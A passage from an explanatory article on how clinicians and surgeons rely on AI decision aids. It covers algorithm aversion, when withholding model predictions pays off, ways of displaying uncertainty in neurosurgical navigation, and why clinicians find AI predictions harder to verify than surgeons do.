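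The assistant's benefit may also look larger than it would in a clinic, because the cases were unusually difficult and the doctors without AI could not look anything up. One of the researchers works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

Doctors can also trust a system too little. Medical Economics describes research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a computer's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgment. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts. A warning that makes doctors distrust a sound model can therefore also harm patients.

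### Alarms, maps, withheld results and named checks

A system could warn its users with a single alarm, show how uncertain each result is, withhold the result, or ask them to check one particular thing. None of these experiments compared all four approaches on the same task, so the evidence for each is indirect.

The study by Jabbour and colleagues gives some idea of when withholding a prediction is worthwhile, because it measured how well clinicians did with no AI at all. Suppose there is a probability p that a prediction is as misleading as those of the biased model. Showing it without a heatmap changes the clinicians' expected accuracy, in percentage points, by

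2.9 (1 − p) − 11.3 p

This is zero when p is about 0.20, so on these figures a hospital should withhold predictions if the chance of such a serious fault is above one in five, and otherwise keep showing them. The threshold would differ for another model or disease. But the calculation shows why switching off a model after every drift alarm could do more harm than good, since many changes in data leave the predictions accurate.

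Withholding also works only if people can still do the task unaided. The German surgeons worried that navigation would keep beginners from developing this ability. To test this, Manzey's group had 21 medical students practice the ear operation five times, with about half of the students using the self-stopping drill. All the students then operated without it. Both groups had improved, and the researchers found no sign that the automated help had hindered anyone's learning. But the study was small and covered a few weeks of learning at most. Medical Economics mentions endoscopists whose own skills may have declined after they used AI to examine the colon.

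The most encouraging result for graded displays of uncertainty still comes from Simpson and colleagues' simple targeting task. Geshvadi and Frisken's game, described by NA-MIC Project Week, is somewhat closer to an operation because players see an MRI scan made uncertain by brain shift and must decide at each spot whether to cut out the tissue.

Other designs are meant for planning, when the surgeon has more time to study them. Geshvadi describes one by Frisken and colleagues that combines uncertainty from brain shift with uncertainty in outlining structures on the scan, then draws the risky areas with soft edges. A surgeon may find this helpful the day before an operation but too complicated to read during it.

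Tests with neurosurgeons are still rare. Siddiqui, Brouwers and colleagues note that there is limited evidence on whether showing uncertainty influences surgeons' decisions, and designed a user study with maps of the brain's nerve fibers to examine both the decisions and the surgeons' confidence in them. A display that changes a decision is an improvement only if the new decision is better, which is difficult to judge when nobody knows exactly where the fibers run.

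Asking the user to check one specific thing has the least direct evidence behind it, although surgeons already do this when they check a landmark. Its main advantage is that it gives the user a fact from outside the system. The 20 hours of training in Pakistan taught doctors to evaluate AI critically, which is more general than telling them to repeat a particular blood test before accepting a particular diagnosis. An experiment could compare the two approaches cheaply using written cases.

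### The surgeon's view and the clinician's

A surgeon who suspects the display is wrong can touch a vessel and compare its position with the one shown. Surgeons also learn to expect brain shift, so they have a familiar explanation for a mismatch. A clinician who reads that a patient has a 20 percent risk of dying can't check the prediction as directly. The clinician can look for signs that the patient is getting worse, but a useful prediction often comes before those signs appear.

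This difference probably makes clinicians more dependent on the system. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred more to an AI program when its output was harder to verify. It also cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals, who were less accurate when the AI was wrong than when they worked without it.

Clinicians can still be misled when they can see the evidence. The radiologists in the mammography experiment could see every image, yet even the most experienced got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. A mammogram can support more than one reading, so a suggestion can influence what the radiologist sees in it. A landmark check is less open to this influence, but deep in a resection cavity the surgeon may have no clear landmark within reach and may then interpret the tissue according to what the display shows.
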